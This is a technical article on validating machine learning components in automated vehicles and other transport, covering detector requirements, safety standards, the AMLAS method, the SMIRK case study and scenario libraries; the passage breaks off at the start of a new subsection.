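# Validation of machine learning in safety-critical transport: scenario libraries, approval and monitoring after deployment

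## Learned components in transport and why they are hard to test

Machine learning produces software from examples. Engineers collect inputs together with the outputs they want, and a training algorithm searches for a function that connects the two. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an object detector that finds people in a camera image or a driving policy that decides when to steer and brake. Cars, aircraft, trains and ships increasingly contain learned components. Validation means showing that a vehicle with such a component is safe enough for its intended use. Manufacturers, test laboratories and public authorities all take part.

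Safety engineers are used to checking software against a written design, but nobody writes down the behaviour of a learned component in that way. This difficulty arises in road transport, aviation, rail and shipping. Validation of machine learning is most developed for automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions.

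### From the camera to the brakes

A pedestrian detector in an automated car, for example, takes a camera frame as input. One high-definition frame holds 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, or over six million numbers, and other software usually shrinks or crops it first, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.

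Engineers train the detector on pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y holds the boxes and labels people attached to it. They assume that an unknown function f links images to correct labels, and look for a function h that approximates f. The algorithm adjusts the parameters of h to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs of h are from the labels. The detector must also work on images outside the training set, and a small training loss does not guarantee that.

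Further software links the detector's boxes from successive frames into tracked objects, predicts where each object will go and chooses a manoeuvre. The detector can therefore cause harm in two opposite ways. It can miss a pedestrian, or it can report one where there is none and trigger "ghost braking". *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) analyses both hazards for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. The paper rates a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but a controllable one, because SMIRK assists a human driver who can still brake. Ghost braking leaves the driver no chance to react. In a car without a driver, a missed pedestrian is no longer controllable in this way.

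A single missed detection rarely matters, but a run of them can cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that loses an object after nine consecutive missed detections. In its scenario, where a car is stopped ahead, five further misses lead to a crash. An average error rate is a poor guide to this danger because misses are not independent from frame to frame. A dark coat or a low sun that hides a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next. For a detector that misses 7% of objects, the most that SMIRK's requirements allow for pedestrians within 50 metres, assuming independence would put the probability of nine misses in a row at only about four in a hundred billion. SMIRK's requirements also limit clusters of errors: in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

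A more accurate detector can make a car brake worse. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, built a simple controller that places each detected object on the road and keeps those that overlap a corridor 2.4 metres wide. It calculates the deceleration needed to stop 2 metres behind the most constraining object, then tells the car to keep speed, decelerate or brake hard. They fed it the same detector's output at low and high image resolution. On 3,376 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the higher resolution changed the braking score in only 273. Across several datasets and controllers, 34–62% of the changes that affected the score made it worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus at the higher resolution that it had missed at the lower one. The bus was outside the car's path, but the position estimate put it inside, so the controller braked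 hard unnecessarily.

These percentages may not hold for a production car, because the experiment used general-purpose detectors that were not tuned for driving and scored single decisions instead of whole journeys. Still, the bus example shows that whether a detection helps depends on the software that receives it, so a test of the detector alone cannot show whether it will help.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

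On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit a woman at 39 mph and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's automated driving system detected her by radar 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the label changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change the software discarded her tracking history, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It first placed her fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms, and relied on the human operator, who had been looking down at a phone.

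The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but investigators found that its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", as quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). According to the NTSB's final report, the software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it continually classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the victim as one.

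Safety engineers distinguish between dangers caused by faults and those caused by functional insufficiencies. A fault is a defect that makes a system depart from its intended function, such as a severed cable, a dead sensor or a programming bug. A functional insufficiency is a weakness that makes a system behave dangerously even when it works as its makers built it. The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) divides functional insufficiencies into insufficient specification, where the makers did not foresee or describe what the system should do, and insufficient performance, where the system cannot do it well enough. The Tempe system had both, because its design did not properly account for people crossing mid-block and its classifier could not consistently classify what it detected. The older car standard for faults, ISO 26262, is based on the assumption that the intended function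 is itself safe.

ISO names machine learning as a technology to which functional insufficiencies are especially relevant. For example, a detector may overlook a wheelchair user because its training images contained few wheelchairs. A workshop would find no fault in it, and replacing the computer with an identical one would not fix the problem.

### What conventional certification asks for

The established way of developing safety-critical systems starts from hazards. Engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is, decide on safeguards and write them down as safety requirements. They divide the requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts, down to individual units of code. Then they test each unit against its requirements, then the assembled parts, then the vehicle. Engineers call this process the V-model because diagrams of it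 run down from the vehicle to the units of code and back up again.

Aviation applies the scheme most literally. *DO-178C Guidance*, by the tool vendor Rapita Systems, explains that under the standard for airborne software, every piece of source code must trace up to a low-level requirement and from there to the system requirements, and every requirement must trace down to code. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests execute. Code that no test reaches may be dead, may do something nobody asked for, or may point to a missing requirement. *AC 20-115D*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recognises guidance that sets out objectives for each stage of this work, activities that meet them and the evidence an applicant must show.

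These methods belong to an engineering tradition with a strong safety record. The US National Academies' consensus report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights, which means a person flying once a day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. The methods work well for a rule such as applying the brakes when the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below ten metres. An engineer can state the rule in a sentence, point to the lines of code that implement it and test it at 9.9 and 10.1 metres.

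### Where the steps fail

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that rules can only partly specify human categories like "pedestrian", and that the rest takes examples. Partial rules still help; a detector could discard any supposed pedestrian more than nine feet tall, for instance. But no list of rules covers a child crouching beside a pushchair or a man carrying a mattress, so the training images serve as the specification, and they can never be complete. Safety then depends on the detector responding to an image between two training examples with something between their labels, which the National Academies caution is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms.

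Learned components also lack logic that an assessor can read. Training produces a long list of numbers, the weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes the aviation report CoDANN II, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper also argues that repeatable tests lose their value because the output is non-deterministic by design. That claim is too strong for a detector whose weights no longer change, since the same frame will ordinarily produce the same boxes. Such a detector is still hard to test because a pass on one frame gives little assurance about a slightly different one.

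Structural coverage also loses most of its meaning. An ordinary neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a few frames can execute nearly all of its code without revealing how it treats cyclists at dusk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) also expresses doubt that the measure captures a model's behaviour. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the car standard then listed for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to learned components at all. Many others could still be used, mostly those that treat a component as a closed box, such as testing boundary values.

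Engineers can test a learned component statistically by counting its errors over a very large number of trials. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that statistical evaluation of safety-related software remains controversial. Such evaluation also depends on the trials resembling real use, which is hard to ensure because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in service. The National Academies trace this shift to three causes. The training data may have gaps, as when a detector trained on clear days encounters fog. Engineers may have trained the component on simulated images, which differ from real ones. Finally, the mix of situations may change. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, and some rare cases will become common when a car moves from a business district to a street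 full of schools.

A learned component can also be right for the wrong reason. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. It would have passed tests whose pictures had the same link between animal and background. A detector's error rate therefore depends on its surroundings as well as on the detector itself. In a presentation on assurance evidence, NASA (2024) contrasts learned components with physical parts, for which engineers can often use a simple criterion such as a breakage rate for the part as a whole.

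Retraining undoes some of what testing has established. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce different solutions from the same data, and that two networks can behave alike while differing widely inside. New data may change the solution again. A programmer who repairs ten lines of ordinary code can show which functions depend on them, whereas training on new pedestrian images may alter every weight in a detector, including those that affect its detection of people it used to recognise. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the mismatch between aviation's staged approvals and a method that improves by repeated training as a recurring challenge. The problem would be greater for a component that kept learning in service. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the FAA's roadmap for AI separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning"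 ones, whose adaptations may weaken their original safety profile.

### The gap between two engineering cultures

According to the National Academies, a divide between professions underlies these technical problems. Machine learning researchers mostly compete on the average performance of isolated components, while safety engineers want parts whose behaviour they can trace and whose failures they can anticipate. Their committee contrasts 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems.

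The comparison is rough because the accuracy figure, from a 2019 paper, counts mistakes per photograph, while aviation engineers usually state such targets per hour of flight. Most misread photographs would also hurt nobody. Still, the difference is more than seven orders of magnitude, and the committee concludes that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close it. The rest of the system has to provide the remaining safety. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can detect what a camera misses, and if a detector reliably reports its own uncertainty, the car can slow down when that uncertainty is high.

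The report is less clear about how much to expect of the learned component. One finding calls for redesigned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions, but elsewhere the report accepts that learned components will never be perfect. A car that tolerates some missed pedestrians seems achievable sooner than a pedestrian detector that meets that standard. More importantly for testing, the committee also finds that a system's ability to notice unfamiliar objects depends on assumptions about future novelties that nobody can check before deployment. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from systems in service.

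### The terms and the order of work

A few terms recur in every branch of transport. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as roads, weather, speeds, places and times. For example, Uber confined its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, but allowed driving at night. A scenario describes a sequence of traffic situations for testing a system, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van as a car approaches.

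A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The process that Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK requires 34 items of evidence even for one learned component in a deliberately minimal ODD. Under type approval, an authority approves a design before vehicles go on sale. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its vehicle complies with the rules, and the authority may investigate later.

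Validating the pedestrian detector starts with specifying the ODD and what the detector and the car must achieve within it. Engineers collect scenarios from that ODD, select the ones worth running and test the car in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. They judge the results against acceptance criteria, which state the residual risk allowed, or the behaviour required, before the system enters service. Approval or self-certification follows. Once the car is in use, separate onboard mechanisms can check the detector as it runs, while the maker gathers reports from the fleet.

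When those reports expose a weakness, the maker corrects it, often by collecting new images and retraining. The National Academies call this an "outer loop" and consider it necessary wherever a system will meet things its makers did not foresee. Each correction puts a new detector on the road, and someone has to decide which of the old test results still apply to it.

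## Writing the evaluation specification: operating conditions, requirements, data and standards

An evaluation specification defines what a learned component must achieve, under which conditions, and which data engineers will use to check it. Engineers derive it from the hazards of the whole vehicle, because whether a given miss rate is safe depends on what the vehicle does after a miss.

### From a hazard to a detection distance

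Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from the hazard that an automated car fails to stop for someone on a crossing. They require the vehicle to stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, which would apply equally to a car without learned components. To make the requirement testable, they set the ODD as UK roads in daylight and variable weather. They also assume that people cross only at crossings, to keep the example simple. A real specification would have to drop that assumption, since the woman who died in Tempe was not at a crossing.

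The next step is to work out how far ahead the detector must see. A car at speed v that reacts after t seconds and then brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and comfortable braking that takes off about 20 km/h every second (5.6 m/s²) on a damp road. They put the stopping distance at around 50 metres and require the detector to find pedestrians from there. Braking alone takes only 25 metres at that rate, so the other 25 metres amount to 1.5 seconds of delay or safety margin.

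The braking rate is also harsh for braking described as comfortable, at more than half the acceleration of gravity. At a gentler 3 m/s², braking alone would take 46 metres and leave about 0.2 seconds for any delay before the brakes act. A specification therefore has to state the speed, deceleration and delay along with the distance.

In SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system, the radar passes an object to the detector when a collision is less than four seconds away. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in that time, and most of the detector's requirements apply out to 80 metres.

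### Misses, false alarms and position

A limit on missed frames means little without the frame rate, which affects how far the car travels during those frames. Gauerhof and colleagues allow their detector to miss a pedestrian in no more than one of five frames, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The car in their example takes 30 images a second, so the detector has many chances to find each person. Five frames take a sixth of a second, and the car travels less than three metres in that time. SMIRK has a similar rule but runs at ten images a second, so its car can travel almost ten metres in five frames.

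SMIRK's requirements also show how an average and a limit on clusters can conflict. If a detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the chance of two or more misses in five frames is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴.

SMIRK allows a 7% miss rate within 50 metres. At that rate, 4.2% of sequences would fail, but its rule on sequences allows only 1%. The detector would need a miss rate of about 3% to comply, or closer to 1% if its misses came in long runs.

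False alarms need their own limit. SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and Borg and colleagues derive one requirement from the "if" and another from the "only if". They allow 0.1 false positives per hundred images. At ten images a second, that could mean a false positive every 100 seconds. This would be intolerable if the detector alone could trigger braking, but the limit makes sense because SMIRK uses the detector only to check objects that the radar places on a collision course.

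Engineers must also decide when a detection counts as correct. They usually compare the detector's box with the labelled one by intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In SMIRK, a detection must score at least 0.5 to count as correct. In one test image, the detector drew a box around only part of a pedestrian and scored 0.3, so the detection counted as a false positive, although braking for this person would have been right.

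Some researchers have tried to make such scores reflect the hazard more closely. *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022) relates each detection to the worst-case threat that the pedestrian's possible movements pose to the car's plan. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks* introduces a miss rate filtered by category of error.

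### Robustness conditions and data

The detector must meet its requirements throughout the ODD, and also when a part has degraded, for example when the lens is scratched. Engineers list these conditions and divide each into levels. For a stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues use four levels each for rain, fog and glare angle, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage. This gives 1,728 combinations, and they ask for data on every viable one.

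Across these conditions they require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the bounding boxes. They had begun with three separate requirements: to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, to report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to locate signs to within 1.2 metres. A single score makes models easier to compare, but a low false alarm rate can offset missed signs. Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise safety metrics among their open questions.

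Since the training images serve as part of the specification, they need requirements too. Both teams use four properties:

- Relevance means that the data resemble what the vehicle will meet, such as UK crossings seen through a similar camera at a similar height.
- Completeness means that they cover the range of weather, people, distances, partial views and sensor faults in the ODD.
- Balance means that every important class has enough examples.
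- Accuracy concerns the labels. Gauerhof and colleagues require each box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. If a label cut off an arm, a detector could appear to locate the person within the required 50 centimetres when it had not.

Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against their list. The camera's resolution and position were suitable, but the videos showed no pelican crossings (a common British type with traffic lights), fog, runners or people with disabilities. Most pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres.

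A detector trained on these videos had a log-average miss rate (the miss rate averaged over a range of false-alarm settings) of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Distant pedestrians look small, so the detector was weakest on the kind of image that the 50-metre requirement covers. The written data requirements would have ruled out this data set before training.

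Whether a dataset is balanced depends on the reference chosen. In the Swedish figures that Borg and colleagues used, adult men make up 39% of the population but 57% of pedestrians killed by vehicles. SMIRK's images roughly follow the death figures, but with 50% men and a larger share of women, to reduce a possible gender bias. Someone who wanted equal performance for every group might have chosen equal shares.

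### An untouched verification set

Developers adjust their models in response to test results, so a test set gradually loses its value as independent evidence. Borg and colleagues therefore split their data into development data, internal test data for the developers, and verification data that nobody used until the detector was ready. Engineers from a company that had no part in building the detector led the verification.

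The verification set contained 208,884 simulated images. Its pedestrians were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, none of whom appeared in the other sets. The team tested the detector both alone and with a runtime monitor that rejects images unlike the training data.

| Measure on the verification set | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
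| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The monitor solved that problem but raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Almost all the additional misses involved the road worker. Across all distances, misses of the road worker rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the woman rose from 74 to 87.

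Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement and singled out children as the most difficult group. The average miss rate is within the 7% limit, but their counts imply that the rate for the road worker exceeds it. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in 249 images and the woman in at most 87. That leaves at least 2,591 misses for the road worker in roughly 30,700 images, a miss rate of about 8.4%.

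The development images contained no road workers, which probably explains why the monitor treated road workers as unfamiliar. Under SMIRK's data requirements, the data had to include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The three data sets met this requirement together, but the development set alone did not. A better specification would have applied the requirement to each set and the miss limit to each group of pedestrians.

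### What the standards require

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is the car standard for faults. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and how well people could control it. These ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D, and D requires the strictest development methods. For a pedestrian detector, the standard covers faults such as a computer crash or a memory error that corrupts the weights. It does not cover functional insufficiencies, such as the detector missing a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned.

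ISO 21448 covers those. The 2022 standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and not hazardous, which produces four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses at noon and the detector reliably finds them | Engineers know that a low sun causes misses |
| Unknown | An untested style of coat that causes no trouble | An untested costume that the detector does not recognise as a person |

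Engineers shrink the known hazardous area by improving the system or narrowing the ODD, for example by excluding low sun. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, testing and driving, so that they can treat them as known ones. The manufacturer must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. But nobody can count the unknown scenarios, so the claim that few hazardous ones remain is always inferred from how rarely new ones turn up.

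ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It extends the two older standards to learned components, with guidance on their safety requirements, data sets, verification, safety argument and monitoring in use. A PAS, or publicly available specification, goes through less of ISO's consensus process than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a miss rate for pedestrian detectors, so each manufacturer still has to derive its own.

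UL 4600, a standard from the American standards body UL, covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product. Its third edition, from 2023, added autonomous trucks. According to the National Academies, it requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, including claims about design decisions, risk assessments and tests. It lists the topics a safety case must address but sets no pass mark for the vehicle, so an assessor can show that a topic is missing more easily than that a threshold is too lax.

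### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), gives engineers a more detailed procedure with six stages, each of which produces evidence for the component's safety case.

| Stage | Work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which vehicle safety requirements the component must help to meet | Descriptions of the system and its environment, and the component's safety requirements |
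| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable performance and robustness requirements | The requirements, and results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements with reasons, three data sets, a log of their creation and validation results |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The model, a log of development decisions and internal test results |
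| 5. Verification | Test the model on untouched data and, where possible, prove properties mathematically | Verification results and a justification of the data |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the vehicle's hardware and software | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, and integration test results |

The stages form a loop because a failed verification may send the team back to its requirements or data. The SMIRK team checked its requirements at stage 2 through a formal inspection. Each reviewer studied the document from an assigned perspective, and two weeks later they compared their findings. As a result of the inspection, the team added the requirements to detect pedestrians regardless of their size and appearance.

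At stage 4, several models may satisfy the requirements, and the team has to choose one, for example by deciding whether fewer misses matter more than fewer false alarms. Paterson and colleagues ask the team to put its reasons in writing. At stage 5, they want verification data to contain a disproportionate share of difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The team can gradually add artificial fog until the score falls below 0.90, then compare that level with the fog expected in the ODD. Mathematical proofs can guarantee that small changes to an image will not alter the output, but the methods do not yet scale to many networks used in industry.

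In stage 6, the team repeats the verification on the car's computer because the model running there may differ slightly from the one the engineers tested. A lightweight software library for that computer may store the weights less precisely.

AMLAS mainly covers perception and prediction models trained by supervised learning, in which the training data contain the correct answers. Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS needs further work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. Aviation authorities are developing a counterpart called learning assurance.

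### A fragment of a safety case

AMLAS safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Put into words, one branch of SMIRK's case runs as follows:

- Claim: in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.
- Argument: independent engineers tested the component on data that its developers had never used, and the data represent the ODD.
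- Evidence: 3,499 of the 152,090 sequences in the verification data, or 2.3%, contained two or more misses.

The claim allows only 1% of sequences to fail, so SMIRK's failure rate of 2.3% contradicts it. The reported results still list the requirement as satisfied because they use a limit of 3%. One of the limits may be a mistake, but a reader cannot tell which one follows from the hazard.

The argument also depends on how well the data represent the ODD. SMIRK's simulated world has clear weather, at most one pedestrian and a background that barely changes apart from the clouds. Simulated images can support a claim about that world, but a claim about a real car would need evidence from real streets, where the background varies far more.

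The weakest part of the specification is the connection between the threshold and the harm. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% accuracy requirement from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in simulation that it was workable. No calculation connects that figure, or the 1% of sequences, to the number of people the car would hit. AMLAS makes this gap easy to find because it explicitly lists the assumption that the vehicle-level analysis set the right requirements for the component. If that analysis is wrong, a team can follow all six AMLAS stages and still work to the wrong requirement.

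### End-to-end driving models

Everything so far assumes a detector whose output engineers can check. An end-to-end driving model is a single learned component that turns sensor data into driving decisions. It need not output pedestrian detections, and without them nobody can count how many pedestrians it missed in five frames.

In October 2026, Japan raised the issue of end-to-end driving models in the UN working group on automated driving systems. According to a summary of its paper on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues documents on vehicle regulation, Japan says these models respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. But it is concerned that outsiders can see little of how a model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan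 proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss them along with possible requirements for end-to-end systems, and finally consider amending the rules.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could trace the Uber car's late braking through the system's record of changing object labels. An end-to-end model might leave investigators only the sensor recordings and driving commands. Engineers could replay the recordings with the bicycle removed to see whether the car would have braked. This might show that the bicycle affected the braking, but not why.

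Reproducing a drive is difficult for any automated car because each small steering change alters what the cameras record next. If the driving software is divided into separate modules, engineers can at least look for the first module whose output differed between two runs.

The ODD, the stopping requirement and the untouched test scenarios still apply to a system without a detector. So do the four data properties, although accuracy has a different meaning. If a model learns by imitating human drivers, its labels are the drivers' actions, and engineers must check whether that driving was safe. Developers can also train the model to output the objects it detects. This helps with diagnosis, but the model may identify a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path that does not account for them.

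### Specifying only the vehicle's behaviour

Regulators already write most of their requirements for the vehicle. In *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a French research project's report, Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues observe that none of the performance requirements in the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving refers to an AI component. In addition to those requirements and tests, the European Commission requires the manufacturer to show in documents that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The UN rules take a similar approach, with a safety case that covers the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

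There are good reasons to stop at the level of the car's behaviour. That behaviour is what harms people, and Pham Cong and Luong found that better detection can lead to worse braking. Component thresholds may also be borrowed figures, like SMIRK's 93%. Rules about detectors would favour cars that have one and could become outdated when designs change. The Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities regulate AI through audited management processes covering data, development, testing and changes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this would avoid product-specific AI tests and reapproving each model update.

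Vehicle tests are too few to reveal many weaknesses of a component. The road worker appeared in four of SMIRK's 25 simulated braking scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all four, and did so again when the team varied the scenarios slightly. Only the much larger set of images showed that the monitor handled him poorly. A manufacturer that tested only the vehicle's behaviour would probably have missed this weakness.

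The same 25 scenarios also support the case for vehicle tests. SMIRK braked as early as possible in all of them but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking hardly slowed it before impact. The detector had worked correctly, so no score for its performance on images would have revealed the collision.

A manufacturer with a separate detector therefore needs requirements for both the vehicle and the detector. The authority can set the vehicle's behaviour in law and examine the detector's thresholds through the safety case, without prescribing a miss rate for every design. For an end-to-end model, the manufacturer has to compensate for the missing component tests by running many more driving scenarios and examining the training data more closely. Regulators have not yet decided what to require. The UN's working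 group on AI in vehicles is still defining terms and listing uses, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group's reference document is due in June 2027.

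## Scenario libraries: how test situations are collected, described and shared

Once a manufacturer has written requirements for its vehicle, it needs traffic situations in which to test whether the vehicle meets them. It can drive until these situations occur or collect them in advance. A scenario library is a structured, searchable store of such situations that several companies or authorities can reuse.

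### From kilometres to situations

Car makers have traditionally tested driver assistance systems by driving many kilometres on test grounds and public roads. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, argue that this is not economically acceptable for higher levels of automation. Serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance to estimate how often it has them. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. After a major software change, it might have to start again.

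It would take billions of test kilometres to prove an ADS safer than human drivers, according to the work that Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) review in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*. Most of those kilometres would be uneventful. German researchers named this problem the approval trap. Menzel and colleagues propose deliberately choosing test situations and varying them systematically.

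PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, turned this idea into a common method. According to its successor project, VV-Methods, it had 17 partners and dealt with highway driving at automation Levels 3 and 4. (At Level 3 a person must take over when alerted, while a Level 4 system can reach a safe stop on its own.) The working paper *PEGASUS METHOD* (2019) came from the German Aerospace Center, Volkswagen, Daimler and other organisations. They wanted quality criteria, tools and scenarios that the whole industry would accept for releasing automated cars.

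A workflow diagram from PEGASUS (2019) starts with data from test drives, simulators and accidents, and with knowledge from laws, standards and guidelines. Engineers use both to define a range of possible tests, add pass criteria, run the tests and evaluate the results. Later projects extended the work from highways to cities.

### One cut-in at three levels

Menzel and colleagues describe scenarios at three levels of detail because engineers use scenarios for different purposes. Experts discuss hazards in words, technical requirements specify ranges of values, and repeatable tests require exact numbers.

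*Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (Hungar, 2018), a set of slides from the PEGASUS project, applies the three levels to a cut-in, in which one car moves into another's lane ahead of it. The functional scenario is a short story in which car E, the one under test, follows car L in the right lane of a highway. Car C approaches in the left lane, overtakes E and moves into the space between E and L.

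The logical scenario replaces the story with ranges of values, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range. The middle column below gives some of Hungar's ranges, and the right-hand column shows one of the many concrete scenarios they allow.

| Quantity | Logical scenario | A concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of E and L at the start | 22 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Time until C crosses the lane marking | 2 to 20 s | 5 s |
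| Speed of C at that moment, compared with E | 5 m/s slower to 2 m/s faster | 4 m/s slower |
| Distance from E to C | 3 to 12 m | 9 m |
| Distance from E to L | 25 to 110 m | 40 m |
| Further time until C is halfway across the marking | 0.5 to 4 s | 2 s |

To get the gap between the cars, Hungar subtracts 4 metres from the distance between them to allow for the length of a car. In the concrete scenario the gap is 5 metres. E closes it at 4 m/s, so the cars would touch after 1.25 seconds if neither changed speed. Regulators use this measure, the time to collision, to decide which crashes an ADS must avoid. To turn the scenario into a test case, engineers add a pass criterion, such as no contact between E and C.

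Some combinations of values make no sense. At a distance of 3 metres, E and C would still overlap lengthways, so C would steer into E's side. Hungar's ranges also let C lose up to 40 m/s in as little as 2 seconds before it crosses the marking. That is a deceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. A usable logical scenario needs a range for each parameter and rules that connect the parameters.

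The number of concrete scenarios also grows quickly. Five of the six rows in the table contain a range, and taking twelve values from each would give 12⁵, or 248,832, versions of this one cut-in.

### Six layers of description

A cut-in on a dry, straight road is a different test situation from the same cut-in beside roadworks in the rain. The PEGASUS project sorted such surroundings into layers. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) refined these layers and extended them to cities.

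| Layer | Contents | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road and traffic guidance | Road shape, surface, markings, permanent signs and traffic lights | Two lanes, each 3.5 m wide |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, barriers and similar objects | A guardrail |
| 3. Temporary changes | Changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks | A closed hard shoulder |
| 4. Moving objects | Road users and other movable objects, with their manoeuvres | Cars E, C and L |
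| 5. Environment | Weather and light | Rain at dusk |
| 6. Digital information | Map data, radio messages, states of lights and switchable signs | A variable speed limit showing 100 km/h |

Scholtes and colleagues compare the model to a board game. The first three layers form the board, the fourth holds the pieces, and the last two hang above the board and influence both board and pieces. A traffic light's pole and lamps belong to the first layer because they stay put, while its current colour belongs to the sixth.

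The layers let engineers leave out what a test does not need. To test software that plans a path, they may need only the road, its signs and the other road users. A camera test also needs the buildings and the low sun, because these affect what the camera records.

Different versions of the model place the same object in different layers. Hungar's slides put traffic signs and markings in the second layer, whereas Scholtes and colleagues put them in the first. If two libraries followed different versions, searching both for scenarios with the same second layer would return different results. Scholtes and colleagues wrote their definitions partly to end this confusion.

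### Scenarios from knowledge

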